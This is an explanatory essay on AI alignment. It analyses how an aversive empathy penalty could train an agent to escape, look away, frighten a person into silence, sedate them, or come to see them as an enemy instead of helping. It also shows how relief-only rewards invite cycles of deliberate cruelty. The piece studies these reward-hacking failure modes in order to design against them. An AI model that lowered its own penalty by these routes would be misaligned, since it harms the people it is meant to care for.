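# When empathy is unpleasant: whether training reinforces helping or escaping

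## How an unpleasant empathy signal trains an agent

An aversive empathy signal is a negative reward that a learning agent receives when it detects that someone else is suffering. People seem to have a similar signal, since watching a friend cry is unpleasant, and some AI safety researchers hope an artificial version would help make AI systems care about people. Whether this would work depends on how the agent learns to respond to the signal.

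Suppose an agent is in a room with a crying person and receives a penalty for as long as it registers the crying. It can walk out, so that it no longer sees or hears the person (escape). It can stay but point its camera at the wall or attend to another task (distraction). Or it can find out what is wrong and improve the person's condition, which counts as helping whatever the agent's motive. Any of these stops the penalty, but the person goes on crying if the agent escapes or distracts itself.

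### Learning from relief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, without being told which action was right. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent observes part of its environment, takes an action, and may then receive a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards sometimes counting for less.

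Suppose the scene in the room lasts ten steps, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in which it registers the crying. If it does nothing, its return is −10. If it acts at the end of the third step and immediately stops registering the crying, its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and then seven zeros, so its return is −3. The rewards are the same at every step whether the agent left, looked away or comforted the person, so they do not favour helping.

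A run of zero rewards can still reinforce an action, because many learning methods compare what happened with what the agent expected. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its present policy. For an agent that has mostly done nothing, the value at the end of step three is −7, one point lost for each remaining step. If the agent then walks out, it gets 0, which is seven points better than expected, so training makes it more likely to walk out the next time it is in a similar room.

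Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that a behaviour is strengthened because something unpleasant stopped, or didn't arrive, after it. "Negative" here means that something is taken away, not that the behaviour is punished, which would make it rarer. Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Social drives 1* that the term "negative reward" can confuse people who read both AI and psychology research. In AI research it is a number below zero, whereas psychologists use it for the relief when an unpleasant thing doesn't happen.

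In *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026) discuss animals that back away from a keeper, growl, or charge the fence. They argue that such behaviour often persists through negative reinforcement, because it puts distance between the animal and whatever it dislikes, and that one successful escape is enough to strengthen it. Their new evidence is only two cases, a tiger and an orangutan, but the principle goes back to work with people and pigeons in the 1950s. They regard the animal's behaviour as competent, not as a defect. Likewise, an agent that learns to leave a room where someone is crying has a learning algorithm that works as it should. They also note that an animal can get distance by driving the keeper away, as the agent would if it pushed the crying person out of the room.

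Timing also makes escape more attractive. According to *Learning to Let Go*, a paper on psychedelic therapy, patients who avoid distressing experiences feel better immediately, while the harms of avoidance build up slowly and so have little influence on what they learn. The problem is worse for the agent in the room, because its leaving harms someone else and that harm never enters its reward. Relief is probably not the only thing that strengthens avoidance. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review, proposes several sources of reinforcement, including reduced fear, the absence of an expected bad event, and signals associated with safety. By the same logic, an agent that has left the room a few times might learn to turn back in the corridor before it hears anything.

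Relief signals that something went right without identifying what caused it. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens or weakens. In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the difficulty of dividing credit for a single success among the huge number of internal decisions that preceded it. Pignatelli and colleagues add that feedback usually comes late and carries little information about its causes, which makes luck hard to tell from skill. If a relative consoles the crying person while the agent happens to be staring at the ceiling, staring at the ceiling may get some of the credit for the agent's relief.

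It is harder for an agent to learn that helping ends the penalty than that leaving does, even where helping would end it just as reliably in the long run. Leaving ends the penalty every time, within a step or two. Comfort works only on some people, and it may take ten minutes, during which the agent does many other things.

### What the relief strengthens

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to have values. According to the theory, reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action itself. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, which triggers credit assignment. The thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke, are strengthened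 and generalise. Many such events form a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is near.

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. A friendship-shard, for example, has little influence while someone fills in a tax form. On this view, reward built the shard but need not be what the shard leads the agent to pursue. *Shard Theory* (David Udell, 2022) gives the example of heroin, which most people avoid even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuitry, because they can see it would harm the things they now care about. If that is right, an agent penalized when someone cries need not come to want low penalties. It might come to want people to stop being miserable, and keep wanting this even when it could avoid the penalty more easily by leaving.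 A designer who hopes to produce care with an aversive signal is relying on something like this.

The smile is a favorable example, however. That reward comes when the friend is there and smiling, and although a photograph of the friend might also trigger it, the agent can't earn it by going home early. Credit assignment will therefore mostly reinforce thoughts about the friend and what the friend enjoys, because those are the thoughts that come just before the reward.

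A person's crying can only lower the agent's reward. If the agent registers an amount of distress *d* ≥ 0 at some step, its reward at that step is −*d*, so the highest reward it can get is 0. It gets 0 after comforting the person, but also when it looks at a blank wall, enters an empty corridor, or goes anywhere else without a crying person. Only one of these many ways to get the highest reward improves the person's welfare.

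Whether the agent happens to leave or help affects what it becomes, even though the rewards are the same. The computations running just before it leaves might amount to "crying, door on the left, go", while those running just before it helps might amount to "this person is cold, there is a blanket on the chair". Relief strengthens whichever computations were running, so two agents with identical returns could end up with quite different shards.

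An act of help doesn't show what the agent has learned, either. The agent that fetched the blanket may have been thinking that the person was cold, or that the noise stops when it brings a blanket. In the second case, training has produced relief-seeking, a learned disposition to end one's own unpleasant signal by whatever means is easiest, which that day was bringing the blanket. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good in itself; a dislike forms in the same way before a punishment. When the agent is in the room and the penalty arrives, both "this person is suffering" and "I can hear crying" are active. The agent could therefore learn to dislike the person's suffering, which would give it a reason to help, or to dislike hearing it, which would give it a reason to leave.

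Training quite possibly reinforces both helping and escaping. Udell thinks credit assignment in the brain is crude, and suggests as one plausible rule that it strengthens every computation that began in the last thirty seconds or so. Under that rule, a baby who stumbles on a lollipop would have many computations strengthened at once, including those behind some random twitches. The twitches don't lead to more lollipops, so they end up with little influence, while computations that help predict the reward keep some. In the room, "the person is better" and "the noise has stopped" would both predict relief. The agent would then learn some of each, in proportions that depend on how often each led to relief during training.

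All of this is conjecture about the mechanism. Udell described shard theory as a research programme that would probably fail, while holding that its rivals also had little support, and admitted that it doesn't explain well why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they get older. The argument about the room needs only the claim that training strengthens what preceded the relief, and negative reinforcement alone supports that claim enough to make escape a real possibility. The more hopeful claim, that an agent which learned by helping could come to care about the person, does need shard theory.

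### Why a designer would use such a signal

Despite these problems, there is a case for giving an agent an unpleasant empathy signal: people often come to care about each other, and something like this signal seems to be part of how that happens. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay its author calls speculative, suggests that empathic AIs may be easier to make receptive to human values. Byrnes wants to reverse-engineer human social drives, partly to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

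Pope gave a more general argument in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). Nobody can write down everything that matters in human values, and the parts nobody has thought of are the most likely to go missing. Pope compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface almost exactly, but not the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, which may turn out to matter. A second painter will copy the surface less exactly but will reproduce some of these other qualities without trying to. Pope therefore wants AI systems to form values, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in people.

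Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure, and asked why one shouldn't design a method for pulling an AI towards any goal one likes. Pope answered that such a method probably doesn't exist. Pope thinks that learning processes produce goals, and sees no particular reason why one should be able to make them produce any goal one chooses.

Even if Pope is right, the process that produces people who sit down beside a crying friend also produces people who cross the street to avoid one, and a faithful copy would reproduce both. A designer who copies only the unpleasantness can't be sure of getting even the human mixture. The designer wants a shard directed at the person's welfare, but training may produce one directed at the agent's own relief. The two will look the same from outside as long as helping remains the easiest way to get relief.

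### Byrnes's puzzle

In November 2025, Byrnes described this problem in humans. Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure people feel when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. The displeasure moves people to relieve the suffering, but also to prevent the displeasure itself. Byrnes lists several ways they can prevent it, the simplest of which is to look elsewhere and think about something else. Byrnes finds it unsurprising that people sometimes do this, and asks why they don't do it every time: "how is it that anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend?"

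Byrnes's partial explanations for why people don't turn away from others' suffering all involve something outside the sympathy signal. People enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate and admired. Anxiety draws their attention back to what they would rather not see. Other social drives, including love, make them want to be near each other and think about each other. If these explanations are right, a designer who builds only the unpleasant signal has left out what keeps people from turning away.

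It is hard to say how far to trust this account. The psychology is easy to recognise, but Byrnes offers no figures for how often people look away. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which describes the underlying brain circuit, is a preprint presented as a sketch. When a reader proposed experiments to test parts of the theory, Byrnes doubted that they would settle much, because either result would be easy to explain. The puzzle also assumes that looking away is easy. It usually is for people, who can close their eyes or pick up a phone, but it might not be for an agent locked in a room with a microphone it can't switch off, and then there would be less to explain.

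Besides the aversive signal, what the agent learns depends on how easy each response is, on the environment, and on what the agent can already do when training begins. Ease depends partly on time. In the ten-step example, if comforting the person takes four steps longer than walking out, the agent loses four more points. The environment determines whether there is a door, whether the agent can still hear the crying from the corridor, and whether it will meet the same person the next day.

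The agent's early abilities matter because reward can only strengthen what is already there. An agent that doesn't know how to comfort anyone will rarely do so by accident, but it may well wander out through a door. As Udell observes, a network can't have a shard that responds to something it doesn't represent, so an agent with no concept of how another person is faring can't learn to care about it, however often it happens to help. By contrast, Pope told Filan that language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, and only then go through a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Such a model would already know that a blanket can comfort someone and that a door is a way out.

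## Deciding what the signal responds to and when it is paid

A training program has to represent a person's suffering as a number that it can calculate at every step and that rises when the person suffers. It could calculate the number from what the agent's camera and microphone pick up, or from the agent's own estimate of how the person is doing. In a simulation, it can also use the person's actual condition, which the simulator stores as a variable. These three measures roughly agree while the agent watches the person cry, but they diverge once the agent shuts its eyes, leaves the room, or convinces itself that the person is fine.

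| The penalty depends on | Closing one's eyes | Walking away | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's senses | lowers it | lowers it, once the person is out of sight and hearing | makes no difference |
| the agent's beliefs about the person | makes no difference while the agent remembers | makes no difference while the agent remembers | lowers it |
| the person's true state | makes no difference | makes no difference | makes no difference |

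### Signals based on the senses

The easiest signal to build is one that detects sobbing and tears. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines how such rewards can go wrong. It defines tampering with a reward's input as changing how that input relates to the world, beyond the range the designer meant to allow. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, an agent earns a reward for every diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It earns the most by covering its whole field of view with them and then going to the goal area.

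Everitt and colleagues don't count turning the head as tampering, since a camera should show different things when it points in different directions. This makes an aversive empathy signal harder to protect than the diamond reward in their example. An agent has to collect or fake diamonds to get more of them in view, but it can see less crying just by facing the wall, and a designer can hardly forbid a robot to turn around.

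If the agent and the reward function share one camera, an agent that covers the lens loses the sight it needs for everything else, and Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to tamper. A dedicated crying detector removes that deterrent, because the agent could tape over the detector and still see. A designer who wants a dedicated detector would do better to fix it to the ceiling, out of the agent's reach, though it then covers only that room.

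The designer can also make the reward depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far, which Everitt and colleagues call a history-based reward. They show that if a fixed rule of behaviour exists that reliably does the task, some history-based reward avoids the tampering problem. Their proof uses a reward given only for following that rule, and they concede that a designer who could write such a reward might as well program the rule directly. A more practical version might start the penalty when the agent hears crying and stop it only when the agent sees the person calm. Walking out would then not end the penalty, but the agent could still avoid it by never going in, because it would not hear the crying.

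### Signals based on beliefs

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's reward should depend on its beliefs about the world, and that its observations should serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. Under this proposal, an agent that walks away from a crying person still receives the penalty, because it still believes the person is crying.

A belief-based signal can even remove the reason to avoid finding out whether someone is in distress. Suppose the penalty equals the distress the agent expects, and the agent passes a closed door behind which it thinks there is an even chance that someone is crying. If the penalty for known crying is one point per step, the penalty at the closed door is half a point. Opening the door changes the penalty to either one point or zero, which still averages half a point, and gives the agent a chance to help. This depends on the penalty being proportional to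 the agent's confidence that someone is crying. If certainty is more than twice as distressing as an even chance, as it may well be in people, the agent does better to leave the door shut.

The obvious weakness is that the agent could deceive itself, but Everitt and colleagues found that it need not have an incentive to do so if it plans ahead and judges every plan by its current beliefs. If such an agent considered convincing itself that the person had cheered up, it would predict from its current beliefs that the person would go on crying, and so would give the plan a low score. The result holds if the reward function stays fixed and the agent's internal model has no direct effect on the outside world. A planner that also considers how it will make later decisions may have an incentive to protect its model from any change, including further training by its designers.

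People don't seem to have this protection. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that human sympathy depends on how someone seems to be doing, which leaves room for motivated reasoning. A person can decide that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter much. They can focus on a deformity instead of the face, and stop seeing the sufferer as a person. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, so that the suffering starts to feel good. Byrnes thinks all of these happen. An artificial agent could do the same if a thought such as "she's only doing it for attention" brought it relief.

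The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. A network might represent 90% confidence that the person is crying as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that hadn't been updated to match would then penalise the agent for believing the person was calm. Training also has to lead the agent to form beliefs about the person's condition. If the agent learns its model by predicting what it will observe, and nothing it observes reveals the person's condition, the model won't represent it.

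In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the AI literature are behaviorist, whereas Byrnes thinks human social drives depend partly on what a person is thinking. He worries that a behaviorist penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that an AI will learn to avoid getting caught. Similarly, a penalty for sobs that reach the microphone doesn't distinguish between relieving someone's distress and keeping the microphone from picking it up.

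### Signals based on the person's true state

If the penalty depends on the person's actual condition, the agent can lower it only by changing that condition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) could use such a penalty because its experiments took place in small simulated worlds, where one agent could pass food to another and the simulator supplied the partner's exact energy level. This kind of signal can still be hard to learn from. When the agent's reward depended on the partner's energy but the agent couldn't observe that energy, it learned to hand over food more or less indiscriminately.

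Outside a simulator, nobody has access to a partner's true energy level, so the reward has to use an observation or an inference instead. Yoshida and Man also tried an inferred version. A fixed network turned each agent's energy level into five numbers, which served as its facial expression. Each agent had access to its own energy level and expression, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to infer the level from the expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the estimate in its reward in place of the partner's true energy level.

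The agents still learned to share food, but the set-up favoured that result. Both agents used the same network to produce expressions, reflecting the assumption that members of one species show their feelings in similar ways. A robot whose internal states are nothing like a person's couldn't learn what sobbing means from its own experience. The partner also couldn't hide its distress, and the agent had no action that would stop it from seeing the partner.

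### The spider behind you

A signal that begins with the senses can come to depend on beliefs. Byrnes explains how, using the example of a spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a spider in view, which responds to certain shapes and movements. They can't build one for the thought "there is a spider somewhere behind me", because each brain learns its own concepts from scratch. The detector therefore misses a spider that is out of sight, even though that spider is also dangerous.

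Suppose the brain issues a penalty only when its spider detector fires. At first the animal may also avoid places where it merely suspects a spider, because suspecting one resembles seeing one. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward signal. The learned response spreads to similar situations, but the penalty stays tied to the detector. Since the animal gets no penalty when it only suspects a hidden spider, it learns that hidden spiders are fine and stops avoiding those places. When it does see a spider, it can close its eyes and feel better.

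If generalisation happens before the reward signal is computed, the penalty itself extends to concepts associated with its original trigger. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a learned predictor whose input is whatever the brain is currently representing. The predictor is trained to match the output of a spider detector, and it learns which concepts go with that output, such as the word "spider", cobwebs, or a particular corner of the basement. It can then trigger the same reaction as the detector. An animal that closes its eyes is still thinking about the spider, so it still receives a real penalty and continues to treat hidden spiders as bad.

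According to Byrnes, the predictor doesn't unlearn this, even though it keeps predicting a spider that the detector doesn't detect, because the brain varies how fast the predictor learns. It learns while the person is attending to what they see. While they are imagining or remembering, it still produces output but hardly learns from its mistakes.

A designer could copy this arrangement. The crying detector would train a predictor, the predictor's output would set the penalty, and the predictor would stop learning whenever the person was out of the detector's view. Leaving the room would no longer be enough to end the penalty. The agent would also have to stop thinking about the person, which is harder to do on purpose than closing one's eyes, but evidently possible. Byrnes is very confident that brains contain such predictors, but much less confident about the compassion circuit they are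 supposed to feed.

### Whether the signal arises by itself

All this may be unnecessary if empathy arises on its own in an ordinary learning system. Beren Millidge argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it does, at least in a basic form. An agent can't experience every possible situation, so it needs a reward model, a learned function that predicts how rewarding a situation would be. The reward model works on the agent's internal representations, and a sensible representation of "I am in pain" has much in common with one of "you are in pain", because keeping separate concepts for oneself and for everyone else would take at least twice the storage and data. If the two representations are close, a reward model that has learned to give the agent's own pain a low score will also give a low score to someone else's.

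On this account the agent's reward can be entirely selfish, and concern for others is an error of generalisation. Millidge predicts that empathy should be stronger towards those who resemble the agent, and that it should vary by degrees instead of being present or absent. It may also grow as models get larger, although larger models can also draw finer distinctions. An AI system's empathy would depend largely on whether it represents people as being like itself. Training on human text might bring its representations of itself and of people closer together, but having a data centre instead of a human body might keep them apart. Millidge suggests measuring a system's empathy by showing it test scenes during training.

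Byrnes raised an objection in the comments. Suppose an agent gets a reward for eating chocolate. When it sees someone else eating chocolate, its reward model may predict a reward, but the agent gets none. Learning corrects such errors, so the model should eventually predict a reward only when the agent itself is eating.

Byrnes expanded the argument in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with tofu and feta. No adult likes feta because they like tofu, even though the two look alike, are both food, and can be picked up with a fork. The brain represents them distinctly enough to tell them apart, and experience attaches a separate value to each. "Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" differ at least as much, since only one leaves me full. Byrnes allows that a small child who loves tofu might feel well disposed towards feta until the first bite, and that a baby who likes hugs might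 briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but doubts that the effect on motivation would last even five minutes. The overlap in meaning does last. Thinking about Ahmed's happiness will always involve some of the same neurons as being happy, and an evolved mechanism could make use of that.

Millidge accepted much of this, replying that spillover often does fade and that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. Where spillover survives, Millidge supposes that the brain builds on it. Another region might detect whether the person is a friend or an enemy, then issue a real reward or penalty accordingly. The reward model's prediction would then be correct, so there would be no error to correct.

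Accepting this suggestion means conceding most of Byrnes's point, because the lasting empathy now comes from an additional mechanism. Byrnes found the suggestion vague but of the right kind, and has since proposed a mechanism that again relies on switching learning off. In this proposal, one of the brain's predictors learns what feelings are like, but only while the person is attending to their own body. When they notice somebody else, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. The predictor then predicts how the other person seems to feel, and nothing corrects it because it isn't learning at that moment.

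For a designer, Byrnes has the stronger argument. If the reward model keeps learning from its errors, any spillover will eventually disappear. A designer could preserve it by freezing the reward model early, but it is safer to build the signal deliberately than to rely on an error that happened to remain when training stopped.

They also disagreed about why empathy fades. Byrnes mentioned still cringing when someone takes an unexpected punch in the stomach, but granted that the cringing might stop after seeing it day after day. This could be desensitisation, where the predictor gradually learns that punches to other people don't hurt the observer. Or, because cringing is unpleasant, people could learn to steer their attention away from whatever triggers it. Byrnes thought it was mostly learned avoidance, but wasn't sure.

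Millidge thought desensitisation was more likely, arguing that both pleasant and unpleasant empathy fade. If people managed their attention to feel better, they would avoid the unpleasant kind and seek out the pleasant kind, so only the unpleasant kind should fade. Neither Millidge nor Byrnes offered data. In a later comment, Byrnes moved some way towards Millidge's view, admitting to being fairly desensitised to punches on television. The same comment suggests why a cringe might fade slowly. If a flicker at the edge of a person's vision has a 2% chance of coming before a blow, tensing the stomach fifty times to be ready once is worthwhile, so the brain shouldn't learn much from a false alarm.

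The two explanations require different repairs. If the agent is desensitised, its signal no longer works, so making it look at the person won't bring the penalty back. The designer would have to retrain the predictor on real cases of distress. If the agent has learned avoidance, its signal still works, and the penalty would return as soon as something forced the agent to look at the person.

### Paying for the level or for the change

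The designer also has to decide when to pay. Let *D*<sub>t</sub> be the distress registered at step *t*, whether it comes from the senses, beliefs or the true state, and let β be a positive number that sets the size of the payments. A level payout charges the agent at every step for the distress registered at that step:

*r* = −β*D*<sub>t+1</sub>

A change payout rewards a fall in distress and penalises a rise:

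*r* = β(*D*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Suppose β is 1, and the registered distress over five steps is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The level payout gives −1, −1, −1, 0, which adds up to −3. The change payout gives −1, 0, 0, +1, which adds up to 0. Under the change payout, the agent is penalized once, when the distress appears, and waiting beside the person brings no further penalty. Relief then earns a positive reward, which it never does under a level payout.

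The change formula comes from work on how animals regulate their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state, such as temperature or blood sugar, and the ideal one. Reducing this distance is rewarding, and increasing it is punishing. Yoshida and Man use the same formula but add half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so relieving the partner is rewarded half as much as relieving the agent by the same amount.

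If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the intermediate levels of distress cancel out, and the total reward for changes in distress is β times the drop from start to finish. An agent could let someone cry for an hour, comfort them in the last minute, and receive the same total reward as if it had comforted them at once. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk between two fixed points on a hillside, where the total climb minus the total descent is the same whichever path one takes.

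Discounting changes this. Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which each later step counts for less than the one before. In a task with no fixed end, the discounted sum of change payouts is

β*D*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ) × β(*D*<sub>1</sub> + γ*D*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*D*<sub>3</sub> + …)

The first term is the distress at the start, which the agent can't affect. The second is the total penalty under a level payout, multiplied by 1 − γ. The same behaviour is therefore best under both payouts, which is the discrete form of a result Keramati and Gutkin prove. An agent that discounts does better by ending distress early, because the reward for relief is discounted less when it comes sooner.

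The factor 1 − γ matters once the agent has other things to do. Suppose γ = 0.99, as in Yoshida and Man's simulations, and a person will cry indefinitely unless someone comforts them. Comforting them at once is worth 100β if the reward depends on the level of distress at each step, but only β if it depends on the change in distress. If comforting them meant giving up another task worth 10β, the agent would help under the level reward and do the other task under the change reward. The designer can compensate with a larger β, but has to know to do so.

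A theorem about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning, leads to the same conclusion. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a reward for moving between states doesn't change which policy is best if the reward is the difference in some quantity between those states. For an agent that discounts future rewards, the distress version of such a reward is β(*D*<sub>t</sub> − γ*D*<sub>t+1</sub>). It might help the agent learn faster, but it could never make helping worthwhile if it wasn't already. The change payout equals this reward minus β(1 − γ)*D*<sub>t+1</sub>, a small level payout, and only that level payout can affect which policy is best.

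### Rewarding relief alone

A designer might want to drop the penalty and keep the reward, because punishing an agent for walking in on someone who was already crying seems unfair and teaches the agent to avoid unhappy people. The reward would then be β(*D*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t+1</sub>) when distress falls, and zero otherwise.

Rewarding the agent when distress falls, without penalising it when distress rises, encourages cruelty. Suppose the agent frightens a contented person, raising their distress from 0 to 1, and receives nothing. It then comforts them, returning their distress to 0, and receives β. Alternating between these actions for ten steps earns 5β, while leaving the person in peace earns nothing. The same problem arose in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to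 ride in circles around its starting point.

Penalizing the rise in distress closes the loophole, but only by a small margin. When the signal responds to the full change in distress, frightening the person brings a penalty of β and comforting them one step later brings a reward worth γβ, so at γ = 0.99 the agent loses 0.01β each round. Even a small added reward for being thanked may make the cycle worthwhile again. A signal that responds to the level of distress leaves a wider margin, because it gives a penalty of β for each step that the person spends frightened.

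How an agent can exploit a reward given only for relief depends on what the signal responds to. If the signal depends on the senses, the agent can look at a crying person, look away, collect the reward and look back. It can repeat this as fast as it can blink, without hurting anybody. If the signal depends on beliefs, the agent would gain by making itself worry about someone and then reassuring itself. The agent would have to make somebody suffer only if the signal depended on that person's true state.

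## Listing the responses that lower the signal and working out what each earns

Training raises an agent's return, so a designer can predict a lot about the agent by listing every response that would lower its penalty and adding up the return from each. These totals don't account for how often an untrained agent would try each response, but they show which one training favours once the agent has tried them all.

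Besides escaping, distracting itself or helping, the agent can silence the person. It might order them to be quiet, frighten them, or shut them in a soundproof room. Any of these ends a penalty based on sound and leaves the person at least as unhappy as before.

Sedation is harder to classify. A sedated person stops crying and may also stop suffering, so sedation could lower even a penalty that depends on the person's true state. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that human sympathy has the same weakness. It gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put them in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, whatever the person has asked for. Byrnes thinks the wish for other people's approval usually outweighs this motive. Sympathy can also lead someone to give a friend what the giver would want, or to bring relief now even if it makes things worse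 later. For example, an agent could lower its penalty for an afternoon by soothing a person with toothache and never mentioning a dentist.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five ways in which a person's sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering:

- The observer isn't thinking about the sufferer at all.
- The observer is thinking about the sufferer, but not as a person. The sufferer may seem like an automaton, for example, instead of someone who acts on what they feel.
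- The observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, which makes the suffering feel good.
- The observer sees the sufferer as unimportant. This weakens sympathy without turning it off. Byrnes proposes that the brief bodily arousal people feel on seeing someone multiplies their sympathy, and that it reflects how much seems to be at stake.
- The observer believes the sufferer is doing well.

Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but a rough one shows what a designer would be copying:

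*r* = −*A* × *P* × *F* × *M* × *d*

*d* is how much distress the observer believes the other person is in. *A* is 1 while the observer attends to that person and 0 otherwise. *P* is 1 if the observer sees the other as a person and 0 if not. *F* is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and *M* is a positive number for how important the other person seems. Helping lowers *d*, and so does persuading oneself that the person is fine. The other four failures each change one of the multipliers instead.

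Accurate beliefs therefore stop the agent from lowering *d* by deceiving itself, but it could still know exactly how miserable someone is and escape the penalty by coming to regard them as an enemy. A designer can remove that option by fixing *F* and *M* at 1. *P* is harder to do without, because sympathy can also respond to things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears. To tell these from people, the agent needs some test of what counts as a person, and training can reinforce any way of looking at people that makes them fail the test.

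### A worked example

Suppose a scene lasts twenty steps whatever the agent does. The agent starts in a room with someone who will cry throughout unless the agent comforts them, and it loses one point for each step in which it registers the crying. Looking away takes one step and leaving takes two. Frightening the person into silence takes three steps and doubles their distress from then on. Helping takes six steps and works half the time. If it fails, the person goes on crying and the agent stays without trying again.

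If the reward depends on the level of crying the agent senses, and there is no discounting, doing nothing earns −20. Looking away earns −1 and leaving earns −2, because the agent senses no crying afterwards. Helping earns −6 if it works and −20 if it doesn't, which averages −13. If the reward instead depends on the level of crying the agent believes is happening, and its beliefs are accurate, it is still penalized after it looks away or leaves, so both earn −20 and helping is the best response.

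The table also gives the change payouts, with each reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step after the first. It leaves out the penalty for first noticing the crying, which is the same for every response.

| Response | Level payout, senses | Level payout, accurate beliefs | Change payout, senses | Change payout, accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Look away | −1 | −20 | 1 | 0 |
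| Leave | −2 | −20 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Frighten into silence | −3 | −37 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Help | −13 | −13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a signal based on the senses, helping earns less than looking away, leaving or even frightening the person, under both payouts. A stronger penalty doesn't change the order. If each step of crying subtracted ten points, leaving would earn −20 and helping −130.

When the agent's beliefs are accurate, helping earns seven points more than doing nothing under the level payout, so the agent will help only if the effort takes away less than seven points. A stronger penalty is useful here because doubling it doubles the effort the agent will put in. Under a change payout of the same size, the limit is only about 0.3 points.

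None of this matters unless the agent is penalized or rewarded according to the other's condition. Yoshida and Man also simulated agents that could observe a partner's internal state but whose own well-being didn't depend on it, and these agents didn't learn to help. In the room, an agent that knew about the crying but wasn't penalized for it would earn 0 by doing nothing and lose whatever effort it spent on helping.

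Real agents will often fall between the two kinds of signal, because they leave the room still thinking about the person and then gradually stop. If the agent keeps losing 1 per step for *m* steps after it has left, leaving earns −(2 + *m*), which is worse than the −13 for helping only when *m* is more than 11. A signal based on beliefs can therefore fail to favor helping even without self-deception, if the agent forgets the person too soon.

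The example understates the return from helping, because a real agent could try again after failing. If it kept trying, it would succeed by step 6 in half of cases, by step 12 in another quarter and by step 18 in another eighth, and its average return would rise from −13 to −10.75. An agent with a signal based on the senses would do better to try once and leave if that failed, which earns −7, and better still not to try at all.

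Copying the human multipliers would add some alarming responses. An agent that takes three steps to come to see the person as an enemy loses three points, then gains one for each of the seventeen remaining steps, for a return of +14. No other response in the example earns nearly as much, and this one works just as well when the agent's beliefs are accurate. It would also give the agent a reason to keep the person crying. Deciding after one step that the person matters half as much earns −10.5, which is better than one attempt at helping.

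### Why speed decides

Help in the example is slow and unreliable, and under the level payout its unreliability accounts for more of the gap between helping and leaving. If help worked every time, it would earn −6 instead of −13, but leaving would still earn −2. So for an agent with a signal based on the senses, more skill makes helping the better choice only if it also makes help faster. Help that took a single step would beat leaving if it worked more than about 95% of the time, but few kinds of comfort are that quick.

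Under the change payout, speed matters only because of discounting. Without discounting, looking away, leaving and perfectly reliable help would all earn 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, reliable help earns 0.59 and leaving earns 0.9. With a discount of 0.99, they earn 0.95 and 0.99, and a small extra reward for helping could close that gap. A patient agent that is good at comforting people therefore has much less incentive to leave under a change payout than under a level payout.

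A reward based on the change in distress also penalises increases, so the agent gains nothing overall from repeatedly looking away and back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that, with rewards of this general type, single steps around a loop can still be rewarding. An agent that judged its actions only one step ahead would still look away each time.

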